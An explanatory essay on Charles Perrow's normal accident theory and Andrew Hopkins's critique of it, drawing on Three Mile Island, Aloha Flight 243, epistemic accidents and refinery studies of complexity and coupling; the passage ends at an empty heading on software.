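# Andrew Hopkins's critique of normal accident theory and what it means for AI accidents

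## What does normal accident theory claim?

Normal accident theory is a sociological account of why serious accidents happen in complicated technologies such as nuclear plants, chemical works and aircraft. Charles Perrow, an American sociologist of organizations, began developing it after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and set it out in full in *Normal Accidents* (1984, second edition 1999). He argued that some systems will sooner or later have a serious accident however well people run them, because their parts affect one another in ways nobody can foresee and trouble spreads faster than anyone can stop it. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins has criticized the theory since 1999 as ill-defined and a poor guide to real accidents. Several writers on artificial intelligence have used the theory to argue that AI accidents are inevitable too.

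Collins's review, *Charles Perrow's Normal Accidents*, quotes at length the book's account of an airliner accident in which a short circuit at a coffee maker disabled the landing flaps, a possibility nobody had considered. The plane was flying over Iowa at night when a bundle of wires chafed. Normally this would cause a small short circuit that a fuse would handle, but this bundle ran behind the coffee maker. One wire shorted to the machine, which put a much larger current into the bundle and burned the insulation off the neighboring wires. A circuit breaker that should have tripped did not, though it worked in later tests, and no warning lights came on. The crew could not dump fuel, so they landed 21,000 pounds overweight, without landing flaps or reverse thrust. The brakes caught fire and the plane ran off the end of the runway.

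### Interactive complexity and tight coupling

Perrow attributes such events to two properties of the system. The first, interactive complexity, is the degree to which the system's parts can affect one another in unplanned, unfamiliar or hidden ways. Linear interactions, by contrast, follow the expected sequence of production or are easy to see. Perrow counts a crane about to drop its load on a boiler as linear because, although nobody planned it, the operator knows what will happen next.

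Tight coupling means that the parts of a system have no slack between them. The process runs fast and nobody can pause it or isolate a failed part, so a failure spreads to other parts before anyone can step in.

Perrow (2001), in *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia article that condenses the theory, lists fourteen pairs of features that mark the two properties and their opposites. Eight of them give the idea:

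| Property | Where it is high | Where it is low |
|---|---|---|
| Interactive complexity | Parts sit close together | Parts sit well apart |
| | Common-mode connections (one component serves several others) | Dedicated connections |
| | Indirect information about the process | Direct information |
| | Limited understanding of the process | Extensive understanding |
| Tight coupling | No delay possible | Delay possible |
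| | Fixed order of steps | Changeable order of steps |
| | One way to reach the goal | Alternative ways |
| | Only the buffers and backups that designers put in | Buffers and backups that turn up by luck |

A heat exchanger is an example of a common-mode connection. It saves fuel by using waste heat from one part of a chemical plant to heat another. When it fails, both parts malfunction at once, and the operators see the symptoms of both mixed together.

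Parts that are close together can cause similar damage even if they aren't connected. Perrow describes a tanker, the *Dauntless Colocotronis*, that scraped a sunken wreck in the Mississippi. The gash happened to open where an oil tank adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, thinned in the heat, and leaked past a shaft into the engine room, where it evaporated and exploded. The crew, perhaps not realizing that oil was burning, sprayed the fire with water, which spread it.

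Complexity in this sense has little to do with sophistication. Building fighter planes is difficult but linear, while a university is complex despite having hardly any machinery. Complexity is also a matter of degree, since most interactions in every system are linear. Piccard (2011), in a *Book Review* written for a course at Ohio University, gives illustrative figures of perhaps 90 percent linear interactions in an accident-prone system and 99 percent in a safer one. Perrow classified systems by judgment and had no instrument for measuring complexity or coupling.

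He did not always keep the two properties apart. Perrow (1981), in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island*, the first published version of the theory, wrote of parts that are "highly interactive, or 'tightly coupled,'" as if the phrases meant the same. By 1984 he had made them separate axes of a chart. One example from each cell:

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dam | Nuclear plant |
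| **Loose coupling** | Most manufacturing | University |

The dam and the university are the most useful examples in this chart because each has one of the dangerous properties without the other. A dam is tightly coupled, so when one part gives way, nobody can isolate it, other parts follow, and there may be nothing anyone can do. But the failure is comprehensible, because a component broke and the consequences followed a path that an engineer could have traced beforehand. The collapse is therefore not a system accident, even if it kills many people.

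A university has many surprising interactions, which Perrow remarks that people there value. They seldom do much harm because the university has so much slack. Someone can cover for an absent teacher, a dean can delay or retract a bad decision, and students can take courses in a different order. On an assembly line, in the fourth cell, a fault in the middle will not combine unexpectedly with a fault near the end, and there is usually slack to absorb either. Only systems in the nuclear plant's cell have both surprising interactions and failures that spread quickly.

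A system's position on the chart can change. Perrow thinks the jet engine is more linear than the piston engine it replaced, and that air traffic control became less tightly coupled once controllers could enforce separation rules and narrow lanes. He says that almost all the systems that started out complex and tightly coupled later became less so. This affects how strongly he can claim that accidents are inevitable.

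### Two kinds of accident

Perrow distinguishes system accidents, which he also calls "normal" accidents, from component failure accidents. A system accident involves "the unanticipated interaction of multiple failures." In a component failure accident, one or more parts fail along a path that designers could have anticipated. Both kinds begin with a failure and can involve several, so the distinction depends on whether anyone could have foreseen how the failures would combine.

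Perrow himself estimated that system accidents make up a small minority of failures, even in the nuclear industry. According to Piccard, American plants filed roughly 3,000 event reports a year, and Perrow thought 90 percent of these were incidents, with damage confined to a single part or unit. Of the remaining 300 or so, perhaps 5 to 10 percent were system accidents, which is 15 to 30 a year, or at most one report in a hundred.

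Perrow's later statements add a condition about conduct. In the 2001 article, the quintessential system accident is one in which "no one did anything seriously wrong," managers and designers included. Perrow (2012), in *Getting to Catastrophe*, makes the condition part of the definition, so that a normal accident is one where everyone tries very hard to play safe and the failures interact anyway. This is much narrower than the 1984 wording, because it excludes accidents at badly run plants even when several failures combined in a way nobody expected.

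Many readers misunderstand the word "normal." Perrow used it to mean that a system is inherently liable to such accidents, as people are to death: "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once." He did not mean that the accidents are frequent or expected on any given day. In 1981 he called them infrequent "but far from rare"; in the book he called them "uncommon, even rare."

### From "nothing is perfect" to "inevitable"

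The argument for inevitability starts from the largely undisputed premise that people design, build and run these systems imperfectly. Design, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies and the environment can all fail. Engineers know this, so they add backups, buffers and alarms, each of which guards against a failure that somebody anticipated.

Every so often, though, two or more failures, perhaps small ones, combine in a way that nobody thought of. The combination gets around the safeguards and confuses the operators, who mistake the strange signals for signs of a familiar problem and respond in ways that may make things worse. They have time to discover their mistake if the system is loosely coupled, but not if it is tightly coupled.

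Perrow argued in 1981 that there are too many possible combinations of failures for designers to anticipate them all. The number of possible accidents with multiple causes is "nearly limitless," and it grows far faster than the number of parts. Nuclear operators at the time trained only for accidents that designers had anticipated, which generally had one major cause.

It is worth being careful about how much this proves. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a plant has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a system accident each year, and that the years are independent. The chance of at least one accident over $n$ plant-years is then

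$$1-(1-0.001)^n,$$

or about 33 percent over 400 plant-years and 98 percent over 4,000. Any risk above zero that stays above some fixed level becomes a near certainty if people run it for long enough, and that goes for dams as well as reactors. So "inevitable" by itself says little. Perrow supplies no annual probability, and someone could accept his whole argument and still think the likely wait long enough to live with.

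The theory is distinctive for its account of why safety efforts cannot prevent every accident. Engineers can block the paths to an accident as they discover them, but nobody has a list of the paths to a system accident. Perrow grants that quality control, training and experience make system accidents less frequent, but he denies that these measures can ever prevent all of them.

Perrow also argues that some safety measures make accidents more likely. He wrote in 1981 that normal accidents increase with the complexity of the system, "including the complexity added by the safety features." A backup is another component that can fail and that other components can interact with. In his book he relies on E. W. Hagen, an editor of the journal *Nuclear Safety*, who found that engineers were adding components to prevent several parts from failing from a common cause, and that the added complexity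 was itself producing such failures. Perrow also cites a Ranger space probe that reached the moon without power because a safety device had short-circuited on the way.

The best-known example is the Fermi reactor in Michigan. In 1966 a piece of zirconium, installed as an extra safety feature, came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. The piece did not appear on the blueprints. Piccard points out that Perrow himself classed Fermi as a component failure accident, so it shows that a safety device can cause a meltdown but not that safety devices cause system accidents in particular.

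Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, accept what Perrow says about redundancy but reject the conclusion he draws from it. They argue that redundancy is the only engineering remedy he considers and is among the least effective. Engineers can also replace a hazardous material with a harmless one, remove needless complexity, or loosen the coupling, and these changes often make the system simpler. They can also limit the harm from an accident without predicting every possible cause, as they do by providing lifeboats in case a ship sinks.

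This seems right about redundancy, and Perrow's own remarks about jet engines and air traffic control suggest the same. The defensible version of his claim is that a system will have system accidents for as long as it stays complex and tightly coupled. Whether it has to stay that way is a separate question, often about money. Perrow makes this point about nuclear power. American utilities scaled up a compact naval reactor design for economy, while the Canadian reactors, reportedly more forgiving, were far less efficient.

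### Central or local control

Perrow thinks better organization can't fix a system that must remain both complex and tightly coupled, because the two properties require contradictory ways of running it.

Tight coupling calls for central control. Events move fast, the steps must follow a fixed order, and only people at the top can see the state of the whole system, so operators need to obey immediately, without improvising. Complexity calls for local control, because when small failures interact in a way the manual does not cover, only the people closest to the equipment are likely to work out what is happening, and they need the freedom to ignore the manual. A dam can manage with central control and a university with local control. A nuclear plant needs both together, and Perrow wrote that he and those he worked with "could not find a way to have both." In practice, he found, risky systems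 tended toward central control, which also keeps power where designers and managers prefer it.

The high reliability school, which studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, disagrees. It holds that a strong safety culture lets an organization be centralized and decentralized at once. Dulac and colleagues reply that those systems are neither complex nor tightly coupled in Perrow's sense. Controllers keep aircraft well apart, and in peacetime a carrier can delay or divert a landing. If they are right, the good record of these systems doesn't show that a complex, tightly coupled system can escape the dilemma.

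### What Perrow wanted done

Perrow drew a political conclusion. He wrote in 2001 that if a system is prone to these accidents, and one could kill hundreds of people at once or contaminate large areas of land, society should abandon the system, scale it back sharply, or redesign it to be more linear and more loosely coupled.

To decide which of these applies, Perrow's 1984 book compared each system's potential for catastrophe, from component failures as well as system accidents, with the cost of doing without it. He would abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons, restrict some marine transport and DNA research, and tolerate but improve chemical plants, air traffic control and mining. Complexity and coupling do not settle the choice, since chemical plants sit in the same cell of his first chart as nuclear plants. He treats the two differently because of how many people an accident might kill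 and what the alternatives would cost, and his case is weaker on those points. A 1985 review of *Normal Accidents* in the *Columbia Journal of Environmental Law* called his treatment of the economic consequences "vague and superficial," and noted that he had described his weighing of costs as impressionistic.

His proposals for redesign are more specific. Utilities could move spent fuel pools off the top of their reactors, where he saw no engineering need for them. Operators could build smaller plants, put them farther from cities, and pay the full cost of their accidents. In 2012 he emphasized modules, self-contained units that can fail without making neighboring units fail and that engineers can test one at a time. He thought existing nuclear plants could not be rebuilt that way, and he still wanted them closed.

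## Which accidents does the theory explain, according to Hopkins?

Andrew Hopkins, an emeritus professor of sociology at the Australian National University, has written books on the explosion at Esso's Longford gas plant, the Texas City refinery disaster and the Gulf of Mexico blowout. He prefers to explain major accidents by management failures, especially warnings that people did not pass on or act on.

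Hopkins (1999), in *The limits of normal accident theory*, makes five charges:

1. The theory applies to only a very small category of accidents.
2. Its concepts are ill-defined, which leaves it unclear what the theory covers.
3. In some crucial respects it appears to be wrong.
4. Attempts to expand it with ideas from organizational sociology have actually replaced it.
5. It has very little relevance to policy.

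### How few accidents?

Perrow concedes most of the criticism about which accidents the theory covers. In *Accidents, Normal* he considered four disasters that came after his book *Normal Accidents*: the Challenger space shuttle, the gas leak at Bhopal, the Chernobyl reactor and the Exxon Valdez oil spill. He wrote that none of them was truly a system accident, because designers, managers and workers had made large mistakes in every case and all four were "clearly avoidable." Some admirers had claimed more for the theory than he did. A notice of *Normal Accidents* in *MIT Technology Review* in March 2000 said that the same four disasters bore out his warnings perfectly.

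None of the system accidents Perrow lists in 2001 was a catastrophe, which makes his concession bigger than it looks. He says that several accidents at chemical plants, in aircraft and at sea fit his definition but were not catastrophic. Among the nuclear cases, Three Mile Island did not breach containment, and the others were close calls.

Perrow explains the lack of catastrophic system accidents by saying that catastrophes of any kind are hard to produce. Bhopal required a large volume of toxic gas, the right wind, and people living nearby in flimsy housing with no warning. After Bhopal, the US government counted 17 releases at American plants over 20 years that had the same catastrophic potential, but none caused a comparable disaster. Since system accidents are a small share of failures to begin with, Perrow's theory would predict roughly what we see, a few decades without a catastrophic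 one, but we would expect the same if the theory were false.

Hopkins calls the theory's narrow coverage a "major limitation." Downer (2010), in *Anatomy of a Disaster*, replies that the theory marks out a restricted class of unavoidable accidents and leaves the rest to other theories. Bourrier (2011) likewise notes that Perrow himself was very restrictive about where it applied. This seems a fair answer as far as it goes, because Perrow needs only a few system accidents to show that careful management can't prevent every accident. But those few must be clear cases, so his argument depends heavily on Three Mile Island.

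### Three Mile Island

The accident began in March 1979, when trouble at a water filter cut off the flow of cold water to the plant's cooling system. The backup supply did not help, because someone had left two valves closed after a routine test, and a tag hanging from a switch hid the light that would have shown they were closed. A relief valve then opened and stuck open, letting cooling water escape. The control panel showed the relief valve as closed because the indicator displayed the signal sent to the valve, not its actual position.

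Emergency pumps began injecting water. The operators saw the water level rising in the pressurizer, a tank that regulates pressure in the cooling system, and feared it would fill completely, which can cause serious damage. Pressure in the core was falling, but no instrument showed directly how much water the core held. So the operators cut back the pumps, as they had been trained to do, and the core overheated. More than half of it melted, and all of it might have if someone who arrived about two hours into the accident had not worked out what was wrong.

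Perrow counts four failures here. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. Operators could easily have handled any one of them alone, but the combination produced readings that made no sense, and people responded in ways that would have been sensible for a different problem.

Hopkins (2001) re-examined Three Mile Island in *Was Three Mile Island a ‘Normal Accident’?* and concluded that it was not a normal accident in Perrow's sense. He argues that management failures, particularly in communicating information, readily explain it. Explanations of this kind go back at least to the 1970s, when, according to Downer, the British sociologist Barry Turner studied a series of disasters and found that unheeded warnings had come before every one.

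A lot of evidence supports Hopkins's reading, much of it in the 1981 article in which Perrow called the accident unpreventable. One source of warnings was an incident at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which, like Three Mile Island, had a reactor made by Babcock & Wilcox. The other was a report by Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a utility that was thinking of buying a similar reactor.

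| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 1977 | The relief valve sticks open at Davis-Besse, and the operators cut back the emergency pumps |
| November 1977 | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission receives Michelson's report, acknowledges the problem and tells nobody else |
| February 1978 | Two Babcock & Wilcox staff warn their technical management in memoranda |
| April 1978 | Babcock & Wilcox receives Michelson's report |
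| January 1979 | Babcock & Wilcox replies that it has already considered these matters |
| March 1979 | The accident at Three Mile Island |

Davis-Besse escaped damage because it was running at about nine percent of capacity and the operators found the faulty valve quickly. Babcock & Wilcox sent an engineer, Kelley, who then proposed warning every plant with the same equipment not to cut the pumps too early. His superior, Dunn, also pressed for the warning. Their memo eventually reached the customer service division, which treated it as a question about interruptions to service, although Kelley and Dunn were worried about a meltdown. Months later an engineer asked the responsible manager about it at the water cooler. The manager said something like "it's okay, no problem," and hurried off to a meeting, leaving the engineer unsure which problem he meant.

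Nuclear Engineering International calls the February 1978 memoranda unambiguous and the response "dilatory and irrelevant." Davis-Besse was not the only precedent, as the same type of valve had failed at least 11 times at other plants and once before at Three Mile Island. In *On the Edge*, Marcus and Nichols (1999) describe the accident as an exact replica of events at plants in Ohio and Switzerland.

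Hopkins adds that Perrow's theory is motivated by a wish to shift blame away from front-line operators, and that the management-failure account does this equally well. Operators had indeed been blamed for the Three Mile Island accident. Britain's energy secretary attributed it to "stupid errors," and the President's Commission blamed the operators more than anyone else. But consultants to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had already cleared the operators without saying that the accident was inevitable. They traced the errors to poor equipment design, information, procedures and training, all of which managers can change.

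### Does an ignored warning show that the accident was avoidable?

Perrow knew about these warnings but denied that they made the accident preventable. He wrote that utilities were sending the regulator about 2,000 event reports a year and that nobody had a reasonable system for analyzing them. Most of the things that go wrong in a plant don't lead to an accident. After an accident, investigators know which memo mattered and can pick it out from the rest. Marcus and Nichols observe that lawyers for the victims "invariably find a 'smoking gun'" of this sort.

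Finding an ignored warning behind every disaster explains very little if plenty of plants also ignore warnings and never have a disaster. This is a difficulty for the management-failure account. Perrow pointed out in 2001 that nobody investigates the plants that had the same faults and no accident. Hopkins considers it a strength of his account that it applies to a wide variety of disasters, but some of that breadth may come from how easy it is to find a warning afterwards.

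The point about hindsight is a weak defense of Three Mile Island as a system accident, though, because Kelley, Dunn and Michelson recognized this signal before the accident. They had identified the mistake operators would make and the core damage that could follow. Perrow himself calls Michelson's description "remarkably prescient" and says the accident seemed to be "almost a simulation of two previous accidents at other plants." A system accident involves an interaction that designers could not have foreseen, but engineers at the company that designed the reactor had foreseen the interaction that did most of the harm.

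Perrow's better reply is that the warning might not have worked. Operators had to decide about the pumps before they could tell what kind of leak they had. Some of the manufacturer's experts feared that leaving the pumps on would overfill the pressurizer, which is why the company took so long to act on the memo. After the accident, the company sent out the new instructions. Within months they proved dangerous at another plant, and the company revised them back toward the old ones.

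That makes it doubtful that the memo alone would have saved the plant. But other remedies did not depend on operators remembering it. After the relief valve first failed at Three Mile Island, the plant could have had an indicator that showed the valve's true position, but it got a cheaper kind instead. After the accident, Babcock & Wilcox changed its reactors to shut down whenever the turbine did, so that they relied less on the valve. It could have done this after Davis-Besse.

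Hopkins seems to be right that this accident was avoidable, but it doesn't follow that all such accidents are. Perrow wrote in 2001 that people at all levels of the company did not appear to have tried very hard to prevent accidents, but that even if they had, "an accident was eventually inevitable." This is a claim about what happens over many years of operation, so evidence about ignored memos in 1978 can't refute it.

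Three Mile Island can't support Perrow's theory either. People could have prevented the accident with more effort, so it is little evidence of what happens when they make that effort. It also doesn't meet his stricter 2012 definition of a normal accident, which requires everyone to have tried hard.

### From few accidents to none

Hopkins's criticism grew stronger over the years. In 1999 he wrote that the theory applied to "a very small category" of accidents. In 2001 he wrote that it seemed to apply to relatively few, with Three Mile Island as the prime example, and argued that even this accident did not fit the theory. Hopkins (2014), in *Issues in safety science*, states that the theory "fails to explain any real accident."

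Ruling out Three Mile Island does not show that the theory explains no accidents, because Perrow has other cases, such as the short circuit at the airliner's coffee maker and the tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis*. To dismiss these, a critic would have to show that each one followed a foreseeable path or is explained by bad management. Hopkins's 2014 claim is easier to defend if "real accident" means a famous disaster, since Perrow had already conceded that his theory doesn't explain most of those.

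The theory may also explain part of an accident without explaining how it started, as with Longford, one of Hopkins's own cases. Understanding Society's *Safety and accident analysis* (2019), a blog post on his book about the explosion, describes how many pipes connected the burning plant to two others on the site. Fuel kept flowing in from the other two, and crews could not put the fire out until they had completely isolated the burning plant. This took a long time because people understood the connections poorly. This interactive complexity helps explain why the fire lasted so long, though it doesn't make Longford a system accident.

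Hopkins also argues in his 2014 paper that knowing what caused an accident is not enough to justify recommendations for preventing the next one, which need further argument or evidence from outside the case. By that standard, his own side cannot establish that better communication would keep other plants safe just by showing that poor communication contributed to the accident at Three Mile Island.

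### Additions, or another theory?

Later writers tried to strengthen normal accident theory by adding the organizational failings that Perrow had left in the background. The best-known attempt is *The Limits of Safety* (1993), in which the political scientist Scott Sagan examined accidents and near misses in the American nuclear weapons system. Sagan emphasized bounded rationality and group interests. People in organizations have limited knowledge and attention, so they handle uncertainty badly. Military units and agencies also protected themselves, so training was ineffective, and people often failed to learn from accidents and put production pressures and "macho" values ahead of safety.

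Perrow welcomed this as an expansion of the theory, another reason why accidents in complex, tightly coupled systems are inevitable. Hopkins argues that such additions, which bring in interest groups and power, replace the theory.

One way to decide between them is to ask whether the added explanation still needs complexity and tight coupling. Bounded rationality arguably does, because people's cognitive limits matter more when parts interact in too many ways for anyone to follow. Group interests are harder to fit into the theory, because a mining company can also neglect training and suppress bad news, and Perrow classes mines as linear systems. He answers that risky systems magnify these organizational weaknesses. That would keep the theory unified, but it is an empirical claim that needs to be tested by comparing complex and simple systems with similarly selfish managers.

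Sagan's additions also fit poorly with Perrow's original theory. They explain accidents by production pressures and by people doing something seriously wrong, but Perrow's quintessential system accident happens without either. Perrow, as quoted by Downer, once thought the most original part of his analysis was its focus on "the properties of systems themselves," rather than on the errors people make in running them. Hopkins therefore has the stronger argument about group interests.

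Perrow stretches the theory further, using the term "system accident" for disputes between agencies as well as technical failures. He cites Lee Clarke's study of an office building in Binghamton, New York, contaminated with dioxins. The contamination was a simple component failure accident, but the agencies involved fought unproductively over the cause, the risk and the cleanup. Perrow takes this to show that a whole field of organizations can have a system accident.

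Jean-Christophe Le Coze, a safety researcher at the French institute INERIS, thinks the social material was in Perrow's book from the start. In *1984–2014. Normal Accidents. Was Charles Perrow Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2015), he accepts that the book's technological determinism is too narrow to account for the social side of accidents, but he finds a second message in the book that he thinks may be more valuable. In *Post Normal Accident* (2020), he calls this "One Book, Two Theses" and titles the next chapter "Hopkins, the Unofficial Theorist of NA," where NA stands for normal accident. Hopkins rejects the technological thesis, so the title presumably associates him with the other.

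Le Coze's pairing of the two men makes sense, because Perrow explains preventable accidents much as Hopkins might, though he tends to look for causes higher up. He describes a reinsurance company that found it could earn more by moving premiums between currencies than by insuring carefully. It hired traders, cut its property inspectors, and signed up risky sites to bring in more premiums. The company profited, while the public suffered more fires and explosions. Perrow and Hopkins therefore agree that bad decisions by people in charge cause most accidents. They disagree about whether any accidents would still happen if those people did their jobs well.

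### An accident that nobody could have organized away

Downer argues that some accidents are still unavoidable, and his main example is one that Perrow's theory would classify as preventable. On April 28, 1988, Aloha Airlines Flight 243, a Boeing 737, was flying between Hawaiian islands at 24,000 feet when an eighteen-foot strip of its fuselage tore away. One flight attendant died. The pilots landed the plane with the first-class passengers sitting in the open air.

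Boeing's engineers had planned for a torn fuselage. They had divided the skin into ten-inch panels with straps between them, so that a tear would open one panel like a flap and release the pressure safely. The design allowed for cracks up to 40 inches long. To test it, they drove two 15-inch blades through a pressurized section. They also pressurized and depressurized half a fuselage 150,000 times, twice the number they expected in the plane's lifetime, and no major cracks appeared.

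Unlike the test fuselage, which was new, dry and properly glued, the Aloha plane was 19 years old, had always operated in warm salt air, and had imperfect bonding that let salt water seep between its metal sheets. Cracks almost too small to see formed around a row of rivets, then suddenly joined into one more than 40 inches long. Engineers knew about such cracks but believed they grew too slowly to reach that length between inspections.

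Downer calls this an epistemic accident, one caused by a technical belief that was false even though people had good reasons to hold it. No test can reproduce every condition in which a machine will operate, so engineers have to judge which conditions matter, and some of those judgments will be wrong. Better communication would not have helped, because nobody had the relevant knowledge.

A supporter of Hopkins could dispute the Aloha example, because the official investigation faulted the airline's maintenance program. The airline protested that it had complied with the rules, and Downer thinks it significant that few if any sanctions followed. He also says that Aloha is more an illustration than evidence, and that his argument should stand without it. That is reasonable in philosophy, but it doesn't fully answer Hopkins, who was asking about real accidents. If even the best engineering knowledge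 is fallible, some epistemic accidents must happen, but we can't tell from the argument how many, or whether they make up a noticeable share of disasters.

Downer's comparison of the two kinds of accident also creates a problem for Perrow. Downer holds that the same normal accident is very unlikely to happen twice, since it depends on a freak combination of small faults, and that the events at Three Mile Island might not recur in ten thousand years. But most of the same sequence had occurred at Davis-Besse 18 months earlier. Epistemic accidents, by contrast, tend to recur until someone finds the false belief. Two de Havilland Comet airliners broke up within four months in 1954 before investigators discovered that stress was concentrating at the corners of their square windows. So an epistemic accident is unavoidable only until engineers learn from it. After Aloha, they changed how they manage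 metal fatigue, and Downer reports that nothing like it has happened since.

According to Downer, the risk of an epistemic accident rises with the novelty of the design. A panel made from a new composite material is neither complex nor tightly coupled, yet it may fail in a way nobody has seen before. Downer therefore agrees with Perrow that good management cannot prevent every accident, but he does not base his argument on complexity or coupling.

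## Can complexity and coupling be measured?

Perrow admitted in a footnote to his chart that he had quite possibly inferred some systems' complexity and coupling "from a rough idea of the frequency of system accidents" (quoted in Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, 2009). His example was air traffic control. If it causes few accidents, the analyst assumes it "must" not be highly complex and tightly coupled, and looks for evidence of that.

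This would make the theory circular. Perrow holds that complex, tightly coupled systems have more system accidents, and nobody can test that with a chart based on the number of system accidents. He saw no way to avoid the problem, since he had developed the scheme by studying the same systems he then placed on the chart. He suggested testing the scheme on other systems, with more rigorous concepts.

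Hopkins says the theory needs more rigorous concepts. Sammarco, in *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems*, quotes his complaint about "the absence of criteria for measuring complexity and coupling." Perrow lists features of complex and tightly coupled systems, but he doesn't explain how many a system needs to qualify or how to weigh one against another. If a plant has many feedback loops but keeps its parts well separated, two careful people could classify it differently.

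Readers even disagree about what the terms mean. Perrow uses "tight coupling" mainly to mean a lack of slack and time. Dulac and colleagues define a tightly coupled system as one in which each part is tightly linked to many others, and conclude that tight coupling leads to interactive complexity. Their conclusion makes it odd that Perrow classifies dams as tightly coupled but linear.

Perrow himself seems to have misjudged coupling at least once. Before the year 2000, many people feared that computers unable to handle the new date would fail and bring down whatever depended on them. In *Accidents, Normal* he credits widespread repairs with preventing a disaster. But some cash machines, power plants and traffic lights did fail without setting off further failures, and he concluded that "the world is not as tightly coupled as many of us thought." He inferred this from how few accidents there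 were, which is the method he had worried about in the footnote.

### Accident rates and engineering design

Leveson and her co-authors argue that accident rates do not follow Perrow's chart. If Perrow were right, industries in the complex, tightly coupled cell would have more accidents than the rest. But nobody had accidentally detonated a nuclear weapon in more than 60 years, and commercial aircraft rarely crash. Mining, which sits fairly low on the chart, has long been dangerous. They add that oil refineries and chemical plants have many accidents, although Perrow puts manufacturing in the lowest cell.

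The last example is a mistake. Perrow charts chemical plants separately from manufacturing, in the same cell as nuclear plants, so he would expect a high accident rate there. Mining is a poor counterexample too, because Perrow's prediction is about system accidents, and he says mines typically have component failure accidents. To test the prediction, someone would have to sort accidents into the two kinds, and the dispute over Three Mile Island shows how hard that is.

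Nuclear weapons and aircraft are better counterexamples, although Leveson and colleagues say that the nuclear near misses Sagan collected could be evidence either of luck or of a well-defended system.

Their criticism of how Perrow classified the systems is stronger. He gave each industry a single position, as if all its plants had the same design. That was roughly true of American nuclear power, where the authorities had mandated one basic design. Leveson and colleagues suspect that his familiarity with that industry misled him. Perrow also classified space missions as complex and tightly coupled, although spacecraft designers use very conservative, loosely coupled designs.

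Engineers usually have a choice about how much coupling to build in. In air traffic control, they set separation rules, divided the airspace into sectors that do not interact, limited the handoffs between sectors, and reserved different parts of the airspace for different types of aircraft. These design choices also avoid the circularity in Perrow's own example, because anyone can check for sectors and separation rules without knowing how many planes have crashed.

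Leveson and colleagues also object that the chart covers only the likelihood of an accident and leaves out the hazard, the event that people want to avoid. Perrow treats the transformation of materials as a feature of high-risk systems, and says bakeries are safe because their interactions are linear. The critics reply that a bakery with complex interactions would still be safe, because baking doesn't produce large amounts of energy or toxins that could escape. This is a fair criticism of the chart but less so of the book, where Perrow considered the potential for catastrophe separately when deciding which technologies to abandon.

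### Could any evidence count against the theory?

Silvast and Kelman (2013), in *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?*, conclude that the theory does not appear to be falsifiable, for two reasons. A system that has never had a normal accident could still have one later, so a clean record doesn't refute the theory. Whether a normal accident has happened also depends on how the analyst defines the system, so an analyst could reach either answer by changing the definition.

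The first reason is a problem for the claim that an accident is inevitable, but not for the comparative claim that complex, tightly coupled systems have system accidents more often than other systems do. If researchers followed a large group of plants for ten years and the complex, tightly coupled ones had system accidents no more often than the rest, that would count against Perrow.

The second reason is harder to answer, and Perrow met this problem himself when he thought about the year 2000. He decided that his theory suits single "hard-wired" systems, such as a nuclear plant or an airplane, which may be only loosely coupled to one another. So the same equipment can be tightly coupled when the analyst looks at one plant and loosely coupled when the analyst looks at the whole economy. Researchers can at least fix the system's boundary before they count the accidents, so that they can't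 choose it to suit the result.

Silvast and Kelman would still teach the theory to people who design and operate technology. They argue that even if it is a truism, society does not accept it as one and is therefore setting itself up for continual catastrophes. That is a decent reason to remind engineers that a long safe record does not prove a system is safe. But Perrow needs measurements of complexity and coupling to justify worrying more about a reactor than about a dam.

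### Wolf's refineries

Frederick Wolf, of Pacific Lutheran University, tested the theory on oil refineries in *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001) and several related papers. According to Sammarco, he modeled a refinery as process units, the pipes that link them, and the nodes where they connect and where operators control flow, pressure and temperature. He used the numbers of units, pipes and nodes, along with knowledge of the refining process, to calculate an index of complexity, which represents the maximum number of states the refinery could be in.

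The number of possible combinations grows very fast as parts are added. Ten valves that can each be open or shut have $2^{10}$, or 1,024, possible combinations, and twenty have more than a million. This fits Perrow's argument that designers can't anticipate every combination of failures, although most combinations are presumably harmless.

*Normal accident theory validated* (Wolf, 2002) describes a sample of 70 American refineries from 1993 to 1997. According to Sammarco's summary, refineries with high complexity and tight coupling had more accidental releases of hazardous materials and more fires and explosions. Perrow wrote in 2001 that a paper by Wolf and Berniker had measured complexity and coupling effectively, and that it supported and even extended his theory.

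Wolf's approach avoids several of the problems with Perrow's chart. All the plants he studied were refineries with broadly similar hazards. He scored each one separately and calculated its complexity from its equipment rather than its accident record.

But he was counting releases, fires and explosions, and these include component failure accidents. A leak from a corroded pipe counts as a release even if nothing else went wrong. A refinery with more pipes also has more places to leak, so we would expect more releases even if its parts never interacted in a surprising way. The result is good evidence that complicated refineries have more accidents, but weaker evidence for Perrow's explanation.

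The 2002 paper could also support Hopkins's critique. Wolf found a statistically significant relationship (p = .01) between a refinery's available resources and its accidental releases. He associates resources with coupling, and suggests that tight coupling may result from managers' budget decisions as well as the needs of the manufacturing process. If so, some accidents in tightly coupled refineries are also management failures, because managers decided how much slack to pay for.

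A related paper with the same sample size and dates, *Resource Availability, Commitment and Environmental Reliability & Safety*, controls for complexity and coupling. It links available resources to injury rates as well as releases, but doesn't find that capital spending on health, environment and safety is significantly related to either. Perhaps general slack protects a plant better than extra safety equipment does, as Perrow might expect. Or the plants with the worst records may have had to spend the most, which would hide the benefit of the spending.

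Sammarco instead checked whether measures of complexity match what people find confusing. He had 32 volunteers from an American occupational safety institute operate a more complex and a simpler version of a simulated office lighting system. Across three sets of tasks, their median ratings for predictability were between 2.4 and 2.6 out of 5 for the complex version, and between 4.4 and 5.0 for the simple one. Of the 15 complexity measures he calculated from diagrams of the system's requirements, five correlated with how predictable, observable and usable people found it.

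This is closer to what Perrow meant by complexity than a count of pipes is, since people have trouble following what a complex system is doing. But the study did not involve accidents. Sammarco also did not measure coupling in Perrow's sense, because he chose measures only for features of complexity, such as interconnections and common-mode connections.

### Propagation cost in software

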